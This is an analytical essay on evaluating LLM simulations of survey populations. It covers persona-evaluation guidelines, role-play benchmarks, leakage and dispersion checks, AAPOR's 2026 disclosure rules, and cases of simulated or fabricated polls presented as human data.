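Chen and colleagues conclude that Smallville's metrics match their guideline perfectly, but the match depends on how they label the metrics. In the case study, they spread the five interview topics over the four categories that the guideline recommends for demographics and activity history. In their glossary of metrics, they group all five topics into a single believability measure under external alignment. They also label relationship formation a psychological metric in the case study but a social one in the glossary. Under the glossary's labels, Smallville covers one of the four categories recommended for its personas and one of the three recommended for its task.

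The guideline's bad example is *A Generative Social World for Embodied AI*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its agents had demographics, histories, personalities and relationships, and they planned routes and ran election campaigns. The only metrics were how often agents arrived, how long they took and how well campaign strategies aligned. None tested whether the agents behaved like their personas. According to the guideline, the two tasks alone called for five categories of metric.

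Chen and colleagues quote a reviewer's complaint that the paper had "almost no quantitative experiments", which supports their view that the evaluation was thin. But the reviewer's main concern was that the benchmark couldn't cover many current research methods, and adding a bias metric would not have solved that.

Two hand-picked examples can't validate the guideline, especially when Chen and colleagues derived it partly from one of them. To test it, researchers would need to score many evaluations by how closely they follow the guideline, then check whether simulations that passed the highest-scoring evaluations predict new human data better than those that passed the others.

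### Applying the rule to a poll

Suppose a pollster simulates 1,000 voters to estimate support for rent control, using personas with demographics and political beliefs. The two steps give five categories, and the glossary contains suitable metrics for each:

| Category | Reason for including it | Possible metric |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Demographics and beliefs | Whether a persona's beliefs are stable and fit its choices |
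| Internal consistency | Demographics | How much a persona's answers vary between runs |
| External alignment | Demographics and task | Agreement between simulated and human answers |
| Bias, fairness and ethics | Beliefs and task | Partisan bias and diversity of opinion |
| Performance | Task | Accuracy of the predicted result |

This would be a respectable evaluation. For example, the diversity metric could show that the personas' responses vary too little, and the partisan metric could show that simulated Democrats and Republicans are too far apart.

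However, the guideline specifies only categories, so the pollster still has to choose the metrics. Using the same glossary, the pollster could measure the sentiment of the answers, shifts in a persona's attitude, concision (listed under external alignment), toxic language and the volatility of decisions. These metrics cover all five categories, but none requires asking voters about rent control. The glossary also puts some comparisons with people in unexpected categories. It lists one study's Wasserstein distance under internal consistency and the accuracy of Stanford's digital twins under performance.

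The recommended metrics also depend on how the pollster describes the project. A poll could count as opinion dynamics because it concerns political views, or as simulated individuals because it simulates survey participants. Under the second label, the guideline no longer recommends external alignment or bias metrics based on the task. In this example, it still recommends both because of what the personas contain. But if the personas had only demographics, as many silicon samples do, it would not recommend any bias metrics.

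This gap is serious because it is personas defined by race, gender or disability that have produced caricatures and made groups look more uniform than they are. The gap also may not reflect past practice. For demographic personas, the glossary lists six uses of bias metrics and only two of external alignment, yet external alignment ranks in the top three and bias does not. Chen and colleagues took their ranking from a chart of proportions, which may count metrics differently from the glossary.

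### Popular metrics and valid ones

Even a perfect count would show only what researchers usually measure, and they may choose metrics because they are easy to use or familiar. Most of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review relied mainly on subjective judgement, so a guideline based on those studies would recommend subjective judgement. If researchers follow such a guideline, its metrics will be even more common in the next review, whether or not they work.

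Chen and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in their results. They find that few studies give agents an activity history or social relationships, and they ask whether these attributes matter little or researchers have neglected them. The same question applies to rarely used metrics.

One possible defense of the guideline is that it aims for consistency, and how often metrics are used is a reasonable basis for that. Two studies are easier to compare if both use a familiar metric, even an imperfect one. The paper also acknowledges that existing metrics may not be enough for specific applications, and a pollster following the guideline can still add a bias metric. The guideline also makes researchers consider the persona and the task separately, which would have exposed the main omission in the bad example. It works as a reminder of what to consider, but satisfying it doesn't show that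 a simulation represents anyone.

### Playing a character and representing a public

Another way to evaluate role-playing is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that produces a score. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called RPEval as part of a project on customer-service training. GPT-4o wrote 3,125 characters, from jealous friends to elf warriors, and situations for them to respond to. Volunteers, recruited mainly from AI and role-playing forums, then chose the emotion each character would feel or whether it would say yes or no.

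The researchers kept a situation if at least three people had answered it and more than 55 per cent of them agreed on an emotion, or more than 70 per cent on a yes-or-no answer. A model gets a point for giving the majority's answer. Other situations test whether a model reveals knowledge its character couldn't have. For example, when GPT-4o played a Russian monk in the year 1125 and a visitor asked who directed the film *Inception*, it answered Christopher Nolan.

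| | Emotions | Yes-or-no decisions | Staying in character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of situations | 2,698 | 6,079 | 241 | |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 6% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 74% | 60% | 62% |

The average gives each column equal weight, so a third of it comes from fewer than 3 per cent of the situations. If every situation counted equally, GPT-4o would score 65 per cent and Gemini 67. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

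The scoring rewards the wrong behaviour if the claim is about a population. Suppose 75 per cent of people would say yes in some situation. A model that always says yes gets full marks, while one that reproduces the 75/25 split gets only 75 per cent on average. The benchmark leaves out situations where people split 60/40, although divided opinions are often the reason for running a poll. The design is sensible for judging how well a model plays a single character, where a clear right answer makes scoring easier.

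Staying in character matters for some simulations of real people. Columbia's digital twins answered factual questions more accurately than the people they were modeled on, the same kind of failure as the monk's. But a model that is poor at staying in character can still predict survey answers. GPT-4o nearly always failed to stay in character on RPEval, yet the first version of Stanford's twins, which used GPT-4o, predicted many survey answers well.

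*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks of character acting. It compared immediate replies with replies after step-by-step reasoning for 17 of the models. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. Models specially trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally did poorly.

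To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined cases where reasoning had made one small model's replies worse. They concluded that reasoning distracted the model from its role and made its language too formal for the character. A formal tone would spoil an impression of Jack Sparrow, one of their examples, but it doesn't affect a multiple-choice answer about rent control. Reasoning made Verasight's simulated poll more accurate, though it didn't help on SimBench. Researchers therefore have to test the effect of reasoning on survey data, preferably with current models.

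### What a model can and cannot judge

Two of Feng and colleagues' six benchmarks use a language model as the judge. One uses a model that its developers trained on human ratings, and the other prompts a general model to evaluate the replies. Model judges are fast and cheap, but El Boudouri and colleagues point out that the evaluation is only as reliable as the judge.

This is a particular problem for simulated populations because the judge may share the simulation's errors. A model that associates being blind with talking about blindness may write a blind persona's opinion on immigration that dwells on eyesight, then rate that opinion as realistic. Using a different company's model as the judge may not solve this, since Bang and colleagues found that the two best models in their study usually erred in the same direction.

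A judge that reads one answer at a time, whether a model or a person, also can't detect under-dispersion. If 100 personas all give the same sensible, moderate opinion on rent control, each answer may deserve a high rating, but the population has no one at either extreme. To detect the problem, a researcher has to compare the distribution of the personas' answers with that of human answers.

Models are better suited to narrow checks, such as whether an answer contradicts the persona's age or which option a written reply supports. Researchers can measure a judge's errors by having people rate some of the same answers, then correct its overall rating as they would correct a simulated poll. Suppose a model judges 90 per cent of 5,000 answers to be in character. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the model approves 88 per cent and human raters approve 70 per cent. Full correction lowers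 the estimate for all 5,000 to 90 + (70 − 88) = 72 per cent.

### Checks for a population claim

Later research suggests more specific requirements than the guideline's categories. For the rent-control poll, they would be:

| Check | What the pollster does |
|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Keeps answers about rent control and closely related topics out of the personas and out of any data used to refine the prompt |
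| Leakage | Tests the method on results the model can't have seen in training |
| Baseline | Compares the error with that of a simple guess, such as the latest real poll, and with the sampling error of a human survey |
| Dispersion | Reports the SD ratio beside accuracy, for the whole population and for each important group |
| Repeated prompts | Changes the wording and the order of facts and options, and publishes the range of results |
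| Failed answers | Counts missing or unusable replies separately |

Holding out the question prevents the persona from revealing the answer, but the result may still be in the model's training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* lists three ways to rule this out. Researchers can train their own model, use one with public training data, or study only settings they can verify are newer than the training data.

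Few studies have controlled for leakage. Özkan, citing the review by Anthis and colleagues, counts only one of 53. The review identifies three that tested models on new data. Only one of these, by Hewitt and colleagues, also compared the model with human forecasters, which may explain Özkan's lower count.

The three tests had mixed results. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, GPT-4's predictions remained accurate for unpublished experiments. Kozlowski and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019, and its simulated liberals and conservatives took the same sides on masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates that real ones later took. But Brand and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting what people would pay for unusual toothpaste flavours, even after fine-tuning on survey data about common ones. So a method that passes a leakage check on partisan politics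 can still fail on a new product.

Researchers also need to test the metric itself. Özkan did this by distorting a known human distribution in five controlled ways. The accuracy score fell steadily as the distortions grew, as it should, but detecting a slight loss of variety also required the SD ratio.

Another of Özkan's metrics failed such scrutiny. It was meant to test whether simulated travellers respond to context, and it assumed that they should buy a meal more often on a long flight than on a short one. One model's travellers showed no difference, but the flights also differed in price. The long flight cost 16,000 lira and the short one 1,600, so the long flight used up most of the travellers' budget and they sensibly skipped the meal. After Özkan made the flights equally affordable and reworded the prompt, that model's travellers bought the meal 10 percentage points more often on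 the long flight, and two other models' travellers 35 and 42 points more often.

Repeating a test shows how much of a result is due to chance, provided the repetitions vary the right things. El Boudouri and colleagues ran each model six times on RPEval, and the average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. This figure reflects the randomness of the models' replies, but not their sensitivity to wording or to the order of facts, which changed Shor and colleagues' results considerably.

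Failed replies can distort a result too. In one of Özkan's flight-booking runs, the reply length limit was too low for a model that reasons before it answers, and 91 per cent of the attempts failed. Özkan's software recorded these as failures. If it had counted them as choices of the cheapest flight, the run would have looked like strong evidence that the simulated travellers cared only about price.

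## Disclosure rules for AI-generated opinion data

Readers can ask whether a simulation passed such checks only if they know that it is a simulation. In March 2026, the Axios story *Olivia Walton* (2026) covered a campaign by Heartland Forward, a non-profit in Arkansas, to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The story cited findings by the firm Aaru that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Aaru had simulated these people with AI agents and had not surveyed anyone, but readers had every reason to believe that the findings came from a survey of real people.

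Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm" and marked the change in an editor's note. It kept the words "a majority of people", so readers still have to infer that the people are simulated. Twelve days after the first story, Axios's *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) cited the non-profit's figure that 88 per cent of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious issue, but didn't mention the simulation.

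The misleading language began with the sponsor, Heartland Forward. Its summary of the results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), attributes them to "Americans" and "respondents" and doesn't mention the simulation until its final section. The summary puts trust in physicians at 52.6 per cent and in nurses at 52.1 per cent. Majorities this narrow could easily be wrong, since even the strongest simulation by Morris and colleagues was off by 6.6 points on average. The summary also states that nearly 60 per cent of respondents report that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives, so this figure is only a guess at how many real people would report such an experience. In a press release, Heartland Forward (2026) called the results "national research" that revealed a "massive, bipartisan groundswell of support".

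### A poll with 114 artificial respondents

At about the same time, a small polling firm called the Public Sentiment Institute released a poll that combined 373 people from an online sample with 114 AI agents. The election-forecasting newsletter Silver Bulletin reported the numbers. The firm disclosed the agents in its methodology statement, which the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne reproduced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). But anyone who saw only the results would have assumed that all 487 respondents were people, when nearly a quarter were AI agents.

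Suppose that 50 per cent of the people and 70 per cent of the agents approve of a policy. The combined figure is 54.7 per cent, almost five points above the figure for the people alone. The textbook margin of error would fall from 5.1 points for the 373 people to 4.4 points for all 487 respondents, including agents, so the poll would look more precise even though it had become less accurate.

Counting each agent as a respondent probably also gives the model too much weight. Bang and colleagues found that, on polls taken after the models' training, the best model's prediction was worth 49 respondents, not 114. Simply adding agents to a sample also doesn't measure how far the model's answers differ from people's, as the mixed-subjects design does. According to Silver Bulletin, even a co-founder of Electric Twin, a company that sells simulations, doesn't find the approach particularly defensible.

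### The task force's advice

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) had already set up a task force on AI in surveys, and AAPOR (2026) released its report on 8 May. Rothschild and colleagues wrote it for people who design and run surveys. They regard simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, but their advice depends on the purpose:

| Use | What the model does | Advice |
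|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire | Completes it repeatedly, as different personas, before real people see it | Useful for finding ambiguous wording, excessive length and errors in which question follows which |
| Filling gaps | Supplies missing answers or estimates opinion in small groups | Riskier if the survey reached few or no people in the group, or if the model has to infer a change over time |
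| Replacing respondents | Supplies all the answers | Serious risk of wrong results, even when they look plausible |

Pollsters already use statistical models to fill gaps in survey data. In multilevel regression with poststratification, for example, they estimate how answers vary with characteristics such as age and region, predict the answer of each type of person, and weight each prediction by that type's share of the population. Other researchers can inspect the assumptions behind those predictions, but Rothschild and colleagues warn that a language model can extrapolate beyond the human data in ways that nobody can inspect.

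Researchers usually judge survey quality using the total survey error framework, which covers problems such as unreachable people, refusals to take part and misunderstood questions. Because the framework depends on there being human respondents, it offers little guidance on simulations without any.

The task force wants researchers to disclose, for every use of AI, at least which tasks AI performed, how many respondents were human, and how people checked the AI's work. It recommends further documentation for studies that others should be able to reproduce. Vendors can change a model without notice, so Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that a method still works because it worked before.

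### What the Code of Ethics requires

AAPOR's members amended their Code of Ethics in June 2026. AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026) attributes the revision to a review held every five years, though the timing might suggest a reaction to the Axios case. AAPOR will now review the Code more often because AI is changing quickly.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines participants and respondents as human beings. Silicon samples and digital twins are therefore not participants, and researchers who include them in a study of public opinion must identify them as AI-generated. The Code reserves terms such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come primarily from people. Researchers must also disclose the following when they release results, whether to the public or to a private client:

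- Whether the sample came from random selection, volunteers, AI or a combination.
- How they generated any AI responses.
- The number of human responses from each source.
- What AI did in collecting or processing the data, and how people checked it.
- The limitations of the study, including those of any AI tools.

They must make a reasonable effort to put this information where readers can find it without searching through several documents. Heartland Forward published its summary before these rules existed, but the comparison shows what they would change:

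| Requirement | Heartland Forward's summary |
|---|---|
| No use of "poll" for AI-generated data | "Poll" in the title |
| Clear identification of AI-generated cases | One mention of simulated individuals, near the end |
| How the responses were generated | "Real demographic and behavioral data", with no model, prompt or procedure |
| Number of human responses | Not given |
| Human checks | A general claim of exceptional accuracy |
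| Limitations | None, and a claim that the method avoids bias |

Mixed polls are a harder case. AAPOR's summary of the changes for its members advises against calling AI-generated data "alone" a poll. More than three-quarters of the Public Sentiment Institute's cases were people, so under the new Code the firm could probably still call its release a poll if it clearly identified the agents. (The Code requires such a release to make clear that "not all participants were human", which contradicts its own definition of a participant.)

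Researchers must report how many responses came from people, but they do not have to report those people's results separately. In the example above, a reader would learn that 373 of the 487 respondents were people, but not that only 50 per cent of those people approved. If researchers also had to publish the human results, readers could see how much the agents had changed the overall result.

The rule on human checks is also easy to satisfy. Researchers can link to documentation from the company that supplied the AI, or state that the information is unknown or unavailable. A pollster could buy simulated answers from a vendor, disclose that it doesn't know how the vendor checked them, and still comply with that item. Readers would learn that the checks are unknown, but the Code doesn't require anyone to validate the answers scientifically.

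Its specific rules on margins of error apply to surveys of people, not to simulated answers. A general rule forbids claims of precision that the methods don't support, but a specific rule for simulated answers would be useful because companies already make such claims. After the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink described its forecast as "within margin of error". Silver Bulletin objects that the term is meaningless for a sample of AI agents. A margin of error calculated from such a sample leaves out the errors that all the agents share.

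The March draft of AAPOR's Code would have required researchers to list even items that did not apply to their study, such as payments to respondents when there were none. The final Code has no such general requirement, so if a release doesn't mention AI, readers can't tell whether the pollster used none or failed to disclose it.

The number of human responses may be uncertain, because bots can pose as people in online surveys that anyone can join. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* gives the example of someone who earns $30,000 a month by having five bot accounts complete surveys for a dollar each. Pew selects its respondents at random from home addresses, so a cheat in its panel could earn only about $22. The Code requires pollsters to describe any screening for bots, but any bots they miss will still be counted as people. Rothschild and colleagues also note that real respondents may have a chatbot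 write their answers.

Before releasing data about participants, researchers must now also consider whether readily available AI tools could identify them. This matters for detailed public records like those behind Columbia's digital twins. In its comments on the draft Code, AAPOR's council asked whether researchers can still promise to protect participants once they share their data, even without names and other identifying details. The final Code requires "reasonable steps" to avoid unintended violations of privacy.

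### Who has to follow the rules

AAPOR's members pledge to follow its Code. AAPOR expects other survey researchers to follow it too, but as a professional association it can't prohibit anyone from publishing a simulated poll. The Code places no duties on news outlets such as Axios.

Under AAPOR's procedures for violations, which date from 2009, anyone can file a complaint against any person or firm. The chair of the standards committee has 45 days to decide whether to recommend action. The council can then order an investigation by three to five members whose names remain confidential. The council can censure, suspend or expel a member who has broken the rules. The most severe penalty listed for a non-member is public censure.

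The main practical effect of a complaint may be to obtain missing information. If the firm then supplies it, the chair can recommend that AAPOR take no further action. In one case, AAPOR spent more than a year asking the polling firm Strategic Vision for details of its methods. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* reports that the firm sent only partial information even after a formal complaint, and that AAPOR publicly found it in violation of its disclosure rules. AAPOR did not judge whether the polls were accurate. A process this slow would finish too late to correct most election polls.

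The duty to correct errors is a faster remedy. If a client misrepresents a member's results, the member must correct the claim. If the client made the claim publicly, the member must correct it in as similar a public forum as possible. If Aaru had been an AAPOR member under the new Code, this duty would have given it a reason to object when Heartland Forward called the simulation a poll.

Many simulations never reach the public because companies buy them for market research. The main international code for that industry comes from Esomar, a professional association, and the International Chamber of Commerce. They revised it to reflect AI and the growing use of synthetic data, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code* (2025). Esomar has limited power over non-members. Under its *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026), it examines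 complaints about them only when it considers this necessary to protect ethical standards or the reputation of research or of its members, and it may ask the non-member to stop.

The Insights Association, a US trade body, requires its members to be open about where the data behind a result came from, which populations it represents and how recent it is. AAPOR's requirement to describe how AI responses were generated may cover the same facts, but doesn't list them. These facts matter for a simulation because agents built from two-year-old data can miss a recent change in opinion with no visible sign.

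### Why aggregators refuse simulated polls

AAPOR accepts simulated answers as long as researchers label them. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls and forecasts elections, excludes all polls that use them, including those that mix people and agents. Its first reason is that a poll should ask people what they think, whereas a simulation predicts what they would say.

The second reason is that simulations tend to share their errors. An average of polls is usually more accurate than a single poll because different pollsters make partly different errors, some of which cancel. An aggregator also can't judge from the number of agents how much weight a simulation deserves. If the agents draw on earlier polls, an average could count the same human answers twice.

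Silver Bulletin also excludes polls produced by multilevel regression with poststratification, and FiftyPlusOne excludes predictions from purely statistical models. Both therefore object to treating predictions as new data, even when the predictions don't come from AI.

FiftyPlusOne's rule is stricter than it needs to be for a well-designed mixed study. It would exclude a mixed-subjects estimate even if the researchers had properly corrected the model's bias. But the loss would be small, since the published gains from that design are modest. A pollster could also publish the human results separately, so an aggregator could use them and ignore the simulation.

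### The companies' case

Companies that sell simulations emphasise cost and speed. Fink describes Aaru's method as much faster and cheaper than traditional polling, and more accurate. Silver Bulletin accepts that it is much faster and cheaper but found little public evidence that it is more accurate. A report by Aaru and the consultancy EY contains two examples in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world benchmark, but neither was a prediction made in advance.

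Heartland Forward's summary also describes Aaru's approach as free of respondent fatigue, interviewer effects and bias. The first two claims are plausible, since an agent doesn't get tired or try to please an interviewer. But a language model has biases of its own, and the summary doesn't give readers enough information to judge them.

The savings may be smaller than they seem, because online panels of real people are already fairly cheap. Simulation would save more on groups that are expensive to survey, and companies often present this as an advantage. But Rothschild and colleagues expect simulations to be less accurate for those groups. Nate Silver, the founder of Silver Bulletin, gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. A model might estimate their opinions reasonably well from past data, but it would not detect a change in them. Silver argues that cheap AI analysis makes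 original data from such people more valuable, because a campaign's competitors can all run the same models.

Electric Twin makes a more modest claim. Its co-founder Ben Warner describes polls and simulations as different tools, and doubts that a simulation would predict a person's vote better than asking them. The company uses clients' data about real people to predict how those people would answer further questions, and averages the predictions of several models and prompts. Warner argues that failures in academic studies don't show that a system with much more investment will fail. That is fair, but outsiders can test whether such a system does better only if companies publish their methods and results.

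Gallup has adopted stricter limits than the Code requires. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes its partnership with Simile, the company that grew out of Stanford's work on digital twins. About 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly selected panel gave in-depth interviews, which Simile turns into agents. Marlar and Ritter see possible uses in testing questions, exploring ideas quickly and modelling hard-to-reach groups. Marlar also co-chaired AAPOR's task force.

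Gallup promises never to present simulated answers as human ones or use them for its published estimates of public opinion. It is also testing how quickly the agents' predictions get worse as the world changes. Its early results were close enough to human answers to justify further work, but Marlar and Ritter give no figures, so readers can't yet judge how close they were.

### Invented polls

In August 2026, a previously unknown organisation called Median Strategies published at least three election polls, then admitted that it had made up the results. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that one of the polls gave Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points. Her campaign shared it on social media, and the *California Post* reported it. On the prediction market Kalshi, the price of a bet on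 Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. Median Strategies called the project a "social experiment" and did not reveal who was behind it.

AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication, noting that the responses "were simply made up" and that no individuals had answered questions. Nobody answered questions for Aaru's maternal health results either, but a simulation follows a procedure that its creators can describe and repeat, and that others can test against real people's answers. Median Strategies had no procedure to test. A company that calls a simulation a poll misleads readers about where the numbers came from, but the numbers may still be useful to someone who knows their origin.

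Asking about methods helped stop the fake polls from spreading further. *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne left them out of their databases because basic information was missing, and Median Strategies did not answer their questions. Disclosure rules can expose a firm that has no method to describe, but they may not catch one that lies convincingly. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, acknowledged that a fabricator could have invented plausible answers.

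Later that week, in a post about two suspended pollsters, FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the Public Sentiment Institute, though not because of its AI agents. The firm had disclosed that, in a poll of Florida's Republican primary for governor, it switched some real respondents from Jay Collins to James Fishback because it considered Collins's support implausibly high. FiftyPlusOne also found that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 for polling in June. Knowing how many respondents were human would not have helped readers detect the switch, because the firm had changed real people's answers.
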